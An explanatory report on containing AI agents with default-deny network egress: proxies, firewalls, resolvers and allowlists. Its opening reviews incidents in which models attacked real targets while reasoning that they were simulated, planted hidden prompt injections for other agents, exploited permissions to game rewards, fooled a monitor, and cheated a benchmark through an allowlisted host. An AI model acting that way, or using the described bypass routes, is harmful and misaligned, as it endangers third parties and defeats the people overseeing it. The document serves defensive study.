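AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test, so the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular could not have caused Mythos 5 to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. On 23 October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why the model did this. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation.

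The edits did not lower the attack rate. When asked, Mythos 5 would agree that attacking the target would be harmful, but it attacked anyway. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. A confused model would presumably sometimes make both mistakes. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning and saw it less often in less capable Anthropic models.

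*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that, in an assessment Anthropic published the same day, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A gap this large under similar conditions suggests that the model matters a great deal. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the transcript contained Mythos 5's own earlier steps and another model might be less inclined to continue them.

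AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement about the host deterred Mythos 5. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest tool output, just before the decision, while AISI put the information in a summary of work already under way. The agent may also have explained the information away. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the original incident in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic later saw similar reasoning in simulated tests. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did serious harm, it had accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

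AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in similar scenarios. In a September evaluation, Astra engaged in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models do not always behave better. All of this work concerns cybersecurity tests, and models may act differently if they suspect they are being tested. AISI adds that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish why it acted as it did. Establishing that would require more information about its training.

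### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site. The interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had more privileges than it needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Training then rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI searched its records and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

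A rise during training does not prove that the reward caused it, but an experiment by Anthropic also suggests that rewards can have this effect. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never attacked.

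In Anthropic's own training records, mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of episodes and did not increase as training went on. The company could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it suspects that one contributing factor is that most training environments really are simulations. A model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real may lean towards the answer that was usually right in training.

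Anthropic regrets leaving some tasks out of Mythos 5's training. These were early versions of tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and they rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained the model both with and without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Mythos 5 with a broader set of alignment tasks. The resulting model scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

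### Text that other people or agents leave behind

An agent's tool output becomes part of its next prompt, so someone who can write a web page or file that the agent reads can try to give it instructions. This is called prompt injection. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test tried it on other agents. According to The Hacker News, it addressed a message to several coding agents by name and hid it in a GitHub discussion, where it was invisible on the normal page. None of them is known to have obeyed it.

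The evidence is stronger for messages between agents that were not trying to harm each other. OpenAI considers such messages one of the three main factors in the Hugging Face incident, along with impossible tasks and persistence. Agents working on separate tasks found notes on the message board and turned away from their own work. During one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, increased sharply. In AISI's test, the agents that reused another agent's GitHub accounts had also found its notes.

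Reading directions for an attack may not be enough to make an agent carry it out. When Anthropic simulated the Hugging Face incident with a message board that included directions for the attack, none of its production models carried it out. None of the major incidents of 2026 is known to have started with a hostile outsider's instructions. Such instructions are still a risk for an operator whose agent reads public pages, because whoever writes them could also choose the target.

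### How far instructions and training can be relied on

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI compared how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym under two setups: the simple, generic prompts it uses for research models, and the production version of Codex. Codex adds a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every session) and a harness (the program that runs the model's tool calls). With Codex, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level with the generic prompts. This is the most encouraging figure on instructions, but OpenAI does not give the original rate, so the remaining risk is unknown. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed. An operator who connects a model to a home-made harness therefore can't assume the same benefit.

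A model can also become less likely to follow an instruction as a run continues. Anthropic replayed a run in which Mythos 5 took harmful actions, inserting a reminder shortly before those actions that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning would have been far back. Operators should probably have the harness repeat the limits at every turn, but a model can still misapply an instruction it has just read.

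Better training has helped too. In 150 simulated capture-the-flag runs per model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In a separate test with ordinary software and data tasks that no model could complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The capture-the-flag figures probably overstate the absolute risk, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But the newer models did serious harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and the test cannot show how they would act if they wrongly concluded the same on the real internet.

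Even a very low rate of attacks may be too high for an operator that runs many agents. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 1,000 blocked tasks (an illustrative figure), and that the runs are independent. Over 1,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A second model that monitors the agent could also act as a safeguard, but it can repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. A network rule that blocks unlisted destinations applies whether the agent treats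 a stranger's server as real, simulated or part of its task.

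## How does default-deny egress stop a scan?

Operators usually enforce default-deny egress at several points because no single point has all the relevant information about a connection. A packet filter reads addresses and port numbers but not names, and a DNS resolver handles names but not ports. A proxy gets both names and ports, but only for traffic that goes through it.

The agent from the earlier comparison, which may reach only packages.example.org on port 443, illustrates what each layer adds. During its run, it installs a package, tries to connect to port 22 on 9,000 numeric addresses, and requests a page from www.example.net, which is not on the allowlist.

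### A sandbox with no route of its own

The surest way to prevent a connection is to give the sandbox no network. Linux can run a program in a network namespace, which has its own network interfaces and routing table. If nothing links the namespace to the outside, a program that tries to contact 198.51.100.7 gets an error from the operating system, and no packet leaves the machine. Anthropic does this on Linux for shell commands run by Claude Code, its coding agent.

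*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card. The machine can communicate only with a program on the host, over a few fixed channels. Without a network interface, it can't send DNS lookups or any other traffic over UDP, the protocol most lookups use.

A sandbox like this stops the sweep of 9,000 addresses without inspecting any traffic. It would also stop the package install, so the operator has to add a permitted route out. It covers only the programs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The built-in web tools follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Complete coverage seems to be rare. According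 to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), only some agents have even basic network filtering, and only NemoClaw applies it to browsing, email, shell commands and other tools.

### A firewall outside the agent's reach

Many sandboxes have a network interface, because ordinary software is written to use one. The operator then needs a packet filter, a firewall that compares each packet's addresses, ports and protocol with a set of rules. In the example, the filter would permit packets to the proxy and block everything else, including all 9,000 attempts on port 22.

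The firewall has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes sandboxes where the agent can act as administrator inside its virtual machine, so it could switch off a firewall that ran there. Docker relies on the boundary around the machine instead. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training agents in which a separate container starts first and uses a special privilege to install network rules that the agent's container can't change. Adding this guard and a similar one for inbound traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

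A large operator may also want a second check in case someone takes over the machine that runs the sandboxes. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the egress system of Snowflake, a cloud data company whose customers run their own code on its platform. A virtual cable connects each sandbox to its host, and a filter at the host's end checks the destination address and port of every packet. Packets that pass travel through a tunnel to separate proxies, which check them again against a signed copy of the policy. The filter added less than 50 microseconds of delay in 99% of cases. In two years of operation, Snowflake observed no violation that got past both checks. This is encouraging, although the record would not include a violation that nobody noticed.

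A firewall that openly rejects forbidden packets, instead of silently discarding them, saves the agent's tools from waiting for a reply. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses this approach. Its firewall rule rejects traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, and it applies to the agent's user account, including any programs that the agent's commands start.

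A packet filter can't distinguish between two websites that share an address, or between downloading a file from a server and uploading one to it. Its rules also need numeric addresses, which makes them hard to maintain.

### Why address rules go stale

The operator in the example wants to permit packages.example.org, but the packet filter needs an IP address. The operator could look up the name and enter the result, say 198.51.100.20. This would work until the service added servers or moved to a new address, and then the install would fail. The old entry could also start to permit the wrong machine, since a cloud provider may give an abandoned address to another customer.

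Cilium is a popular networking system for containers. Its *Layer 3 Policies* documentation recommends fixed-address rules only as a last resort. Cilium also accepts rules based on domain names. It passes the container's DNS lookups through its own proxy, records the addresses returned for permitted names, and allows packets to those addresses, respecting how long each DNS answer is valid. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a container allowed to contact one exact GitHub name times out when it tries support.github.com. A pattern rule can instead cover every subdomain of github.com.

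A name-aware firewall like this still filters packets by address, and according to Cilium, its name rules share all the limitations of address rules. If packages.example.org shares one address with 999 other sites on a hosting service, allowing that name also allows traffic to the address, so the agent may be able to reach the other sites.

Some systems look up names in advance. Snowflake does this centrally for each job and keeps the resulting list of addresses and ports fixed while the job runs. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents' code, looks up each name once when the sandbox starts. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which a name points to a harmless address during the check and to a different one when the program connects. However, an address may stop being valid during a long run, and Sandlock can't accept patterns because it needs a concrete address for every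 permitted name. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found that name rules were much more popular with Snowflake's customers than address rules.

### A resolver that answers only for permitted names

A restricted resolver answers lookups for names on the allowlist and refuses the rest. Docker's sandboxes have an internal resolver that enforces the same policy as the proxy. In the example, a direct lookup of www.example.net would fail, and the agent's tool would have no address to connect to. The resolver would not stop the sweep, because the sweep uses numeric addresses instead of names.

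A restricted resolver does almost nothing to stop scanning on its own, but it can stop data from leaving through DNS lookups, which the other layers can miss. A lookup for an unfamiliar name normally goes to a server chosen by the name's owner, and the name itself can carry data. Ghosh notes that an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. To close this gap, Tracekit Box looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved the connection.

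### A forward proxy as the only exit

A forward proxy makes outbound requests on the agent's behalf. Most command-line tools for the web can read the proxy's address from a standard setting. To install a package, the installer connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request for packages.example.org on port 443. If the allowlist has a matching entry, the proxy looks up the name, opens its own connection to the server, still from the operator's address, and relays data in both directions. If there is no match, the proxy returns an error.

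The proxy can apply rules by name because the client includes the name in its request. It can also look up the current address for each new connection, so its rules still work when a site's address changes. Two permitted sites on the same address can have separate rules.

*Permission Denied* uses an allowlist of 205 entries, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, and returns a 403 error for anything else. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training agents by reinforcement learning, adds the reason to the error so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Its proxy can also log requests that a policy would refuse while still letting them through, so an operator can test a list before enforcing it.

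A proxy that accepts only web requests prevents most scanning before it checks its list of permitted hosts. Ordinary port scanners send packets straight to their targets instead of through a web proxy, so their packets can't get out when the proxy is the only exit. In Claude Code's sandbox, UDP traffic and ping packets can't leave at all. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, such as the plain remote-login program ssh and most database clients, can't connect even to a permitted host, which operators may find inconvenient.

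An agent could still write a scanner that sends its requests to the proxy. Port rules stop much of this. In Tracekit Box, an allowlist entry without a port number permits only ports 80 and 443. A proxy that applied this limit to every request would refuse port 22 on any host. The limit would not stop a sweep of port 443, and the web applications behind that port are valuable targets. The allowlist stops sweeps of web ports. None of the 9,000 addresses has an entry, so the proxy refuses every request.

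How well default-deny egress stops a scan depends on the product. In Claude Code, an allowlist entry without a port number permits every port on that host, so the agent could scan all the ports of a package server it is supposed to use. Docker sends all outbound TCP traffic through its proxy, even from programs that ignore the proxy settings. This lets more software work, but an ordinary scanner's connection attempts then reach the proxy, whose rules must refuse them.

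Some proxies ask a person to approve unlisted destinations instead of refusing them immediately. Tracekit Box holds such a connection for up to two minutes and opens at most 30 approval requests per minute. At that rate, requesting approval for 9,000 destinations would take at least five hours, and someone would have to approve each one. Immediate refusal is simpler for an agent that runs unattended, and Claude Code has a strict setting for this.

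### Private ranges and the cloud metadata address

A proxy inside the operator's network can often reach machines that outsiders can't. Private addresses, such as those from 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255, may lead to internal databases or administration pages. Cloud servers also have a metadata service, typically at 169.254.169.254, which gives programs information about the server they run on and can issue temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. An agent with these credentials might start a new server that the egress rules don't cover and scan from there.

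A name's owner can point it at any address, including a private one, so checking the name alone is not enough. The proxy has to look up the name, check the resulting address, and connect to that same address without a second lookup. Tracekit Box works this way. Whatever the allowlist permits, it refuses private, local and metadata addresses and the host's own addresses, even when a client writes them in an IPv6 format. Sandman's outbound guard also blocks the metadata service.

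A complete block on private addresses would also cut off an internal package mirror, the operator's own copy of a public registry. Claude Code is more permissive. It allows connections to a permitted internal name that resolves to a private range, but refuses a permitted name that resolves only to local addresses, including the metadata address. This check on names doesn't apply to connections that go through a separate corporate proxy or that specify a numeric address. Whether a numeric address is allowed depends on the allowlist and the user's permission settings.

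### What changes when the proxy decrypts TLS

Without decryption, the proxy can read the requested name and port and measure how much data passes. The contents stay encrypted between the agent's tool and the server, so the proxy can't distinguish downloading a package from publishing one.

A client could also request a tunnel to a permitted host and then, once the tunnel is open, ask for a different site on the same servers. Tracekit Box prevents this by reading the unencrypted server name at the start of the TLS handshake and requiring it to match the name in the CONNECT request. The encrypted server names that Rescorla and colleagues specified would defeat this check, so Tracekit Box refuses connections that use them.

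Encrypted server names cause more trouble for systems that have no other source for the name. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes an interceptor that holds each new connection for up to 150 milliseconds while it reads the first few kilobytes. It gets the method, host and path from unencrypted web traffic, but only the server name from an encrypted connection. If the server name is encrypted too, the interceptor has to rely on the destination address. A forward proxy still has the name from the CONNECT request, which is a good reason to prefer one.

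To decrypt traffic, the operator creates a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that prove a website's identity, and configures the software in the sandbox to trust it. The proxy then presents its own certificate for packages.example.org, decrypts the request, applies the rules, and forwards the request to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Because the proxy can read the request, the rules can cover its path and method, such as GET for fetching a page and POST for submitting a form.

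*Avalon-M1* gives an example from training tasks in which an agent had to repair a software project written in the Go programming language. The public server that supplies Go packages also offered later versions of the project, which could contain the answer. The proxy therefore blocked the paths of the project and its copies, then allowed the rest of the server. A rule based on the server's name could only have allowed or blocked the whole server.

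Decryption breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate, and programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities need extra configuration. The proxy also handles passwords and keys in readable form, so it becomes a more attractive target. Anthropic leaves decryption off by default in Claude Code and calls the setting experimental, while Snowflake's system doesn't decrypt. An operator whose only concern is port scanning doesn't need decryption, because the other layers can refuse a scan before any content passes. It is more useful against misuse of a permitted site, such as Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI.

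### The example at each layer

The table assumes that the sandbox's only exit is a web proxy, and that the package installer and the browser both use it.

| Layer | Package install | Port 22 on 9,000 addresses | Page from www.example.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without a route | No direct connection; request goes to the proxy | Refused, no packet leaves | No direct connection; request goes to the proxy |
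| Firewall, if the sandbox has a network interface | Permits the connection to the proxy | Refuses all 9,000 attempts | Permits the connection to the proxy |
| Restricted resolver | Answers if the tool looks up the name itself | Not involved | Refuses a direct lookup |
| Proxy | Permitted by name and port | Receives nothing from an ordinary scanner; refuses requests from one that uses the proxy | Refused, no entry |
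| Check on the resolved address | Permitted, public address | Would refuse any private or metadata addresses among the 9,000 | Not reached |
| Decryption, if enabled | Can limit the agent to downloads | Not reached | Not reached |

The operator has much more backup protection against the sweep than against the page request. If someone accidentally set the proxy's list to allow every name, an ordinary scanner would still have no route, but the agent could open any public website. Several of the 2026 incidents with ordinary tasks, such as the false police tip, involved only web requests. To prevent incidents like these, the operator depends almost entirely on the proxy's list being correct.

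### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Network rules are one of its seven layers. Each layer is designed for the case where an attacker already controls the agent completely, so none depends on how well the model behaves.

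The design separates the agent from the sandboxes that run the code it writes. The agent's container can reach only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to its tools, and one external hostname, for the service that runs the model. It can't contact the server that controls the cluster, so any change it makes has to go through the gateway to tool servers that hold the necessary credentials. The code sandboxes normally have no external egress. If a task needs the internet, a person must approve the access, and the traffic then goes through a proxy that inspects it.

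Under this design, the sweep and the page request would fail. The package install would also fail unless someone approved an exception or the operator had already included the package in the sandbox. That restriction is reasonable for an agent that can restart a company's production systems, but it would be a nuisance for a coding agent that installs something new every few minutes.

The sample policy for the agent's container restricts connections by name but permits DNS lookups for any name, so the container could still send data out through lookups. An operator who copies the policy should probably limit lookups to the names the agent needs.

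Podala Narasimha reports that the managed Kubernetes services of Microsoft and Google offer name-based egress rules but Amazon's built-in rules do not, so an operator on Amazon's service needs Cilium or a mandatory proxy. Microsoft charges extra for the feature and warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod (a small group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit). Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name. Podala Narasimha evaluates the architecture using hypothetical attacks and reports no measurements of how well it works or how much it slows things down.

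### The network behind Beam's training

The AI company Reflection built its network for agents that constantly install software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its model Beam with reinforcement learning, using more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. Reflection says it restricts access because agents can harm outside systems through their actions or the volume of their requests, and because internet access creates opportunities for reward hacking.

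Each sandbox has its own network component, which receives every packet the sandbox sends. The component processes these packets with its own networking software and, if the policy permits the traffic, opens a new connection to carry the data instead of forwarding the packets. A scanner's unusual packets therefore don't reach the outside in their original form. The component can refuse a connection openly or drop it, as an ordinary network would, and it works with both kinds of sandbox that Reflection uses.

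The component decides whether to allow a connection based on its destination, protocol and associated DNS lookups, and checks the identity in the TLS handshake where necessary. Permitted traffic travels through CONNECT tunnels to an egress service shared by the whole cluster, along with information about which sandbox sent it and which policy applies. That service routes the traffic, caches frequently requested files, and logs each sandbox's requests.

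The policy can redirect the package install request to an internal mirror or a fixed snapshot of the registry. The agent gets its package, and the request may never leave Reflection's network, although some traffic still reaches outside services. The component would block the sweep and the page request unless a rule permitted them.

Reflection's component accepts traffic from programs that have no proxy settings, so ordinary software should need less adjustment than with a web-only proxy. The design has less redundancy, though, because an ordinary scanner's packets also reach the component, which refuses them only if its policy is correct. To decrypt traffic, Reflection still had to install its certificate authority in several places and configure common package managers to use it. The description of the network includes no figures on how many connections the system refused or how often agents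 tried to get around it.

### Measured results: *Silent Egress*

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest experimental comparison between network rules and instructions. It tested an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with all servers on local machines. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send a secret, such as an access key, from the agent's context to an attacker's address. In the main experiment, the agent contacted that address in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

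To compare defences, Lan and colleagues used a simple version of the attack and ran it 30 times under each of nine conditions, for a total of 270 runs. These are the results for the allowlist and the prompt defences:

| Defence | Share of runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Share in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 0.667 | 0.667 |
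| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Warning and tags together | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The combined prompt defences still let the attack succeed in 17 of 30 runs. With the allowlist, the agent tried to leak the secret every time and never succeeded.

The zero is partly a result of the design. The allowlist had four entries, and Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not among them, so a working list could hardly have produced another result. They acknowledge that a real attacker might send data through a compromised site on the list. The poor performance of the prompt defences is more informative, but it was measured on one small model with a minimal system prompt and the secret placed directly in its context. Current models would probably resist such a crude attack more often.

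Attempt rates were also oddly low under two filters. The agent made an attempt in only 23% of runs under a filter that blocked web addresses containing words such as "password", and in none under one that blocked random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when monitoring is active. But by their description, neither filter changed the model's prompt, so it is unclear how the model could have detected them. The attempt rates are therefore best treated as rough.

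*Silent Egress* measured data leaks, not scanning. Its allowlist result should also apply to scanning, because an allowlist blocks any unlisted address regardless of why the agent contacts it. However, the experiment checked addresses when the agent called its web tool. An agent with a shell could run a scanner without calling that tool, and to stop it the operator would need a firewall or a sandbox with no network route.

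## What should an allowlist contain, and when should an entry expire?

The allowlist in the *Silent Egress* experiment had four entries, which was enough for an agent that only summarised web pages. Coding agents install software from many sources, and ready-made lists for them can have 200 entries or more. Each entry is a destination the agent can reach without approval. Operators usually think about which hosts to include, but pay less attention to what the agent may do at each host and when the permission should end.

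### Starting from observed traffic

The easiest way to draft an allowlist is to run a typical task with the proxy in a log-only setting, such as the audit mode in *Avalon-M1*, and record what it would have refused. This tends to turn up hosts that nobody would have listed from memory. For example, PyPI's index is at pypi.org, but its files are served from another domain.

The network is open during a recording run, so it's safer to record an existing build script or a person doing the task than to record an agent. The log will include usage reporting and other traffic the task doesn't need. Someone should remove those entries and give a reason for allowing each remaining host.

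Another method is to read a known solution and note what it downloads. *Permission Denied* did this for the 89 tasks in its benchmark. The official solutions to 36 of them needed at least one outside host, and together they used 30 domains. The study's general-purpose list of 205 domains contained only nine of the 30, because the researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the test. An operator has no such reason to leave domains out, and a list written for these tasks would have covered every official solution with about a seventh as many entries.

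Some missing allowlist entries will only show up once the rules are in force. When the firewall of GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then use this context to decide whether to add an entry.

### Host, port, method and path

An allowlist entry that names only a host is often too broad. For example, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses the same host for installing packages, which sends GET requests, and publishing them, which sends a PUT request. A rule that permits the host permits both, although an agent still needs an account to publish. Mythos 5 got an account on PyPI before it published its malicious package.

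The remedy is to add the port and the method to the rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex can limit an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. This restriction is easy to apply and would stop most publishing and form submissions, but a GET request can still carry data out in the web address. The restriction also breaks Git, the standard tool for managing source code, which normally uses POST even to download a project. For Git, the path is more useful than the method, because it identifies the project and distinguishes a download from an upload.

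Method and path rules need a proxy that can decrypt the request. Without one, the operator can still choose hosts carefully and avoid broad patterns. The list in *Permission Denied* includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which matches the names Amazon gives to its customers' storage and rented servers. The researchers relied on this breadth for two tasks whose usual sources were blocked, finding copies of the files in Amazon storage. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that commonly permitted domains can also be used to send data out.

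The same allowlist entry can match different hosts in different systems. An entry for a domain also covers its subdomains in Copilot's firewall, but covers only that exact host in *Permission Denied*. PyPI accepts uploads at a subdomain of pypi.org, so an entry for pypi.org would permit uploads under Copilot's rule and block them under the study's. Anyone who copies a list from one product to another needs to check how each matches subdomains.

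### GitHub on the list: the Kimi K3 case

In August 2026, the US firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cheated on a cybersecurity test. Frontier had built the test environment with Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. The allowlist was meant for package maintenance and included PyPI, Debian's package servers and GitHub. According to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the model probed the network and found that it could reach GitHub, although most other sites were blocked. It then downloaded the benchmark's public repository and read the solution.

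Insurance Journal (2026) reported that, according to the researchers, the model had broken out of its sandbox. Frontier clarified on 8 August that the sandbox had never had unrestricted internet access, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* concludes that the incident was not an escape. That seems right, since the model used a connection that the allowlist permitted.

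The parties disagreed about who was at fault. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure Inspect themselves. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged a leak in the sandbox but argued that the model's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other models have. Frontier hasn't published a test of other models with the same gap, so the case is weak evidence about Kimi K3 in particular.

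Frontier recommends denying network access by default. But its environment already blocked most of the web, so this advice alone would not have prevented the problem. The operator also has to check what else is available at each permitted host. GitHub holds hundreds of millions of projects, and a task rarely needs more than a few.

### Policies that change during a run

The agents trained in *Avalon-M1* did the same thing as Kimi K3, and there is more data on them. In OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, the researchers removed the official fixes from the project history stored in the sandbox. Agents then went to GitHub for the fixes in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another set of tasks, downloads of this kind accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

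The researchers could not turn off the network because the sandboxes needed it for setup. Instead, they gave each sandbox its own policy, an ordered list of rules that permit or refuse requests by host, path and method. The policy then lists presets, which are ready-made groups of rules for common sources such as PyPI, npm, Ubuntu's packages and Rust's libraries. The last rule refuses everything else.

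Rule order matters when a preset allows too much. In the Go repair tasks, the rules that block the project and its copies come before the preset for Go packages. If the preset came first, the proxy would allow a request for the project before reaching the rules that block it. Codex's local settings avoid this problem because, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a rule that denies a host overrides one that allows it.

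The policy can also change while the sandbox is running. Setup runs under a broad policy, and the environment switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. The switch isn't complete until the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply. If the proxy checked only new connections, an old tunnel would stay open and the agent could keep using a host that was no longer on the list.

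The researchers acknowledge that the design has limits. When they blocked one source of answers, agents often found another. Like any blocklist, a list of forbidden paths doesn't block the paths it omits. When a task needs only a few paths, permitting just those is safer than permitting the whole host with exceptions.

### Expiry, with an example

The switch after setup is a very short expiry, because the broad permission ends when the agent starts. Other entries can last for days or months and expire at a fixed time or when a particular task closes. An entry needed for longer can have a review date, when a named person has to renew it or let it expire. The operator can also remove any entry that no request has matched for, say, 30 days.

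Suppose an operator's coding agent starts moving a project's tests to a new format on Monday 7 December 2026. It needs software packages throughout the task, sample files from an outside company for this task only, and permission to publish one finished library. All three allowlist entries are for port 443.

| Host | Method and path | Starts | Ends | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| packages.example.org | GET and HEAD, any path | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027, renewable | Head of infrastructure |
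| samples.example.net | GET, /v2/ only | 7 December 2026 | When the task closes, or 14 December at the latest | Project lead |
| packages.example.org | PUT, /our-library only | 10 December, 14:00 UTC | 10 December, 15:00 UTC | Release manager |

The entry for the sample files expires when the task closes on 11 December. The permission to publish lasted an hour. On 7 March, the head of infrastructure sees that the first entry is still in daily use and renews it for another 90 days, to 5 June.

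Suppose the entry for samples.example.net had no end date. The company behind it closes, its domain registration lapses in March 2027, and on 20 May a stranger registers the name. Certificate authorities issue certificates to whoever controls a domain, so the stranger can obtain a valid one and the encrypted connection looks normal. If an old script still refers to the site, the agent will download whatever the stranger puts there, including instructions aimed at the agent. The stranger could also point the name at someone else's server, which would then receive the agent's connections from the operator's address. If the operator reviews its list once a year, on 7 December, the stranger can exploit the entry for 201 days.

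Some existing lists contain old names. The 71-domain preset list for Codex's cloud version and the list in *Permission Denied* both include rubyforge.org, the address of a hosting site for Ruby software that closed in 2014. This doesn't mean that an attacker controls the domain, but everyone who uses these lists depends on its owner continuing to renew it, and few of them are likely to have any use for it.

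GitHub's allowlist form takes a domain or a web address, and the one in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* takes one domain per line. Neither has a field for an expiry date. An operator can keep the dates and approvers in its own file and schedule a program to rebuild the product's list from it every night. For shorter grants, like the hour for publishing, the program needs to run more often.

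The allowlist file has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or the agent could extend its own permissions. Operators also need to check when a change takes effect. In Anthropic's cloud service, archiving an environment prevents new sessions from starting in it, but running sessions continue.

### How much work a fixed list prevents

*Permission Denied* provides the best measurements of how much restrictions reduce agents' performance. It tested 12 models, each with a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The first had no restrictions, the second only removed administrator rights, and the strictest also imposed the 205-domain allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and removed further privileges.

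The proxy ran under the administrator's account, and the agents could not reconfigure it. Like Tracekit Box's proxy, it refused connections to private and metadata addresses. The researchers also tested every sandbox before the agent started, which any operator could do. They tried forbidden actions directly and tried to get around the rules, for example with a numeric address, a different port or a second program. They also checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, they discarded the sandbox and used a new one.

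Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all 12 models, by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Average costs rose by between 16% and 167%, with the largest increase for Grok 4.5. Seven tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. Excluding those tasks, success rates fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

The allowlist probably accounts for only a small part of this. These are the average results for the 82 tasks that remained possible:

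| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

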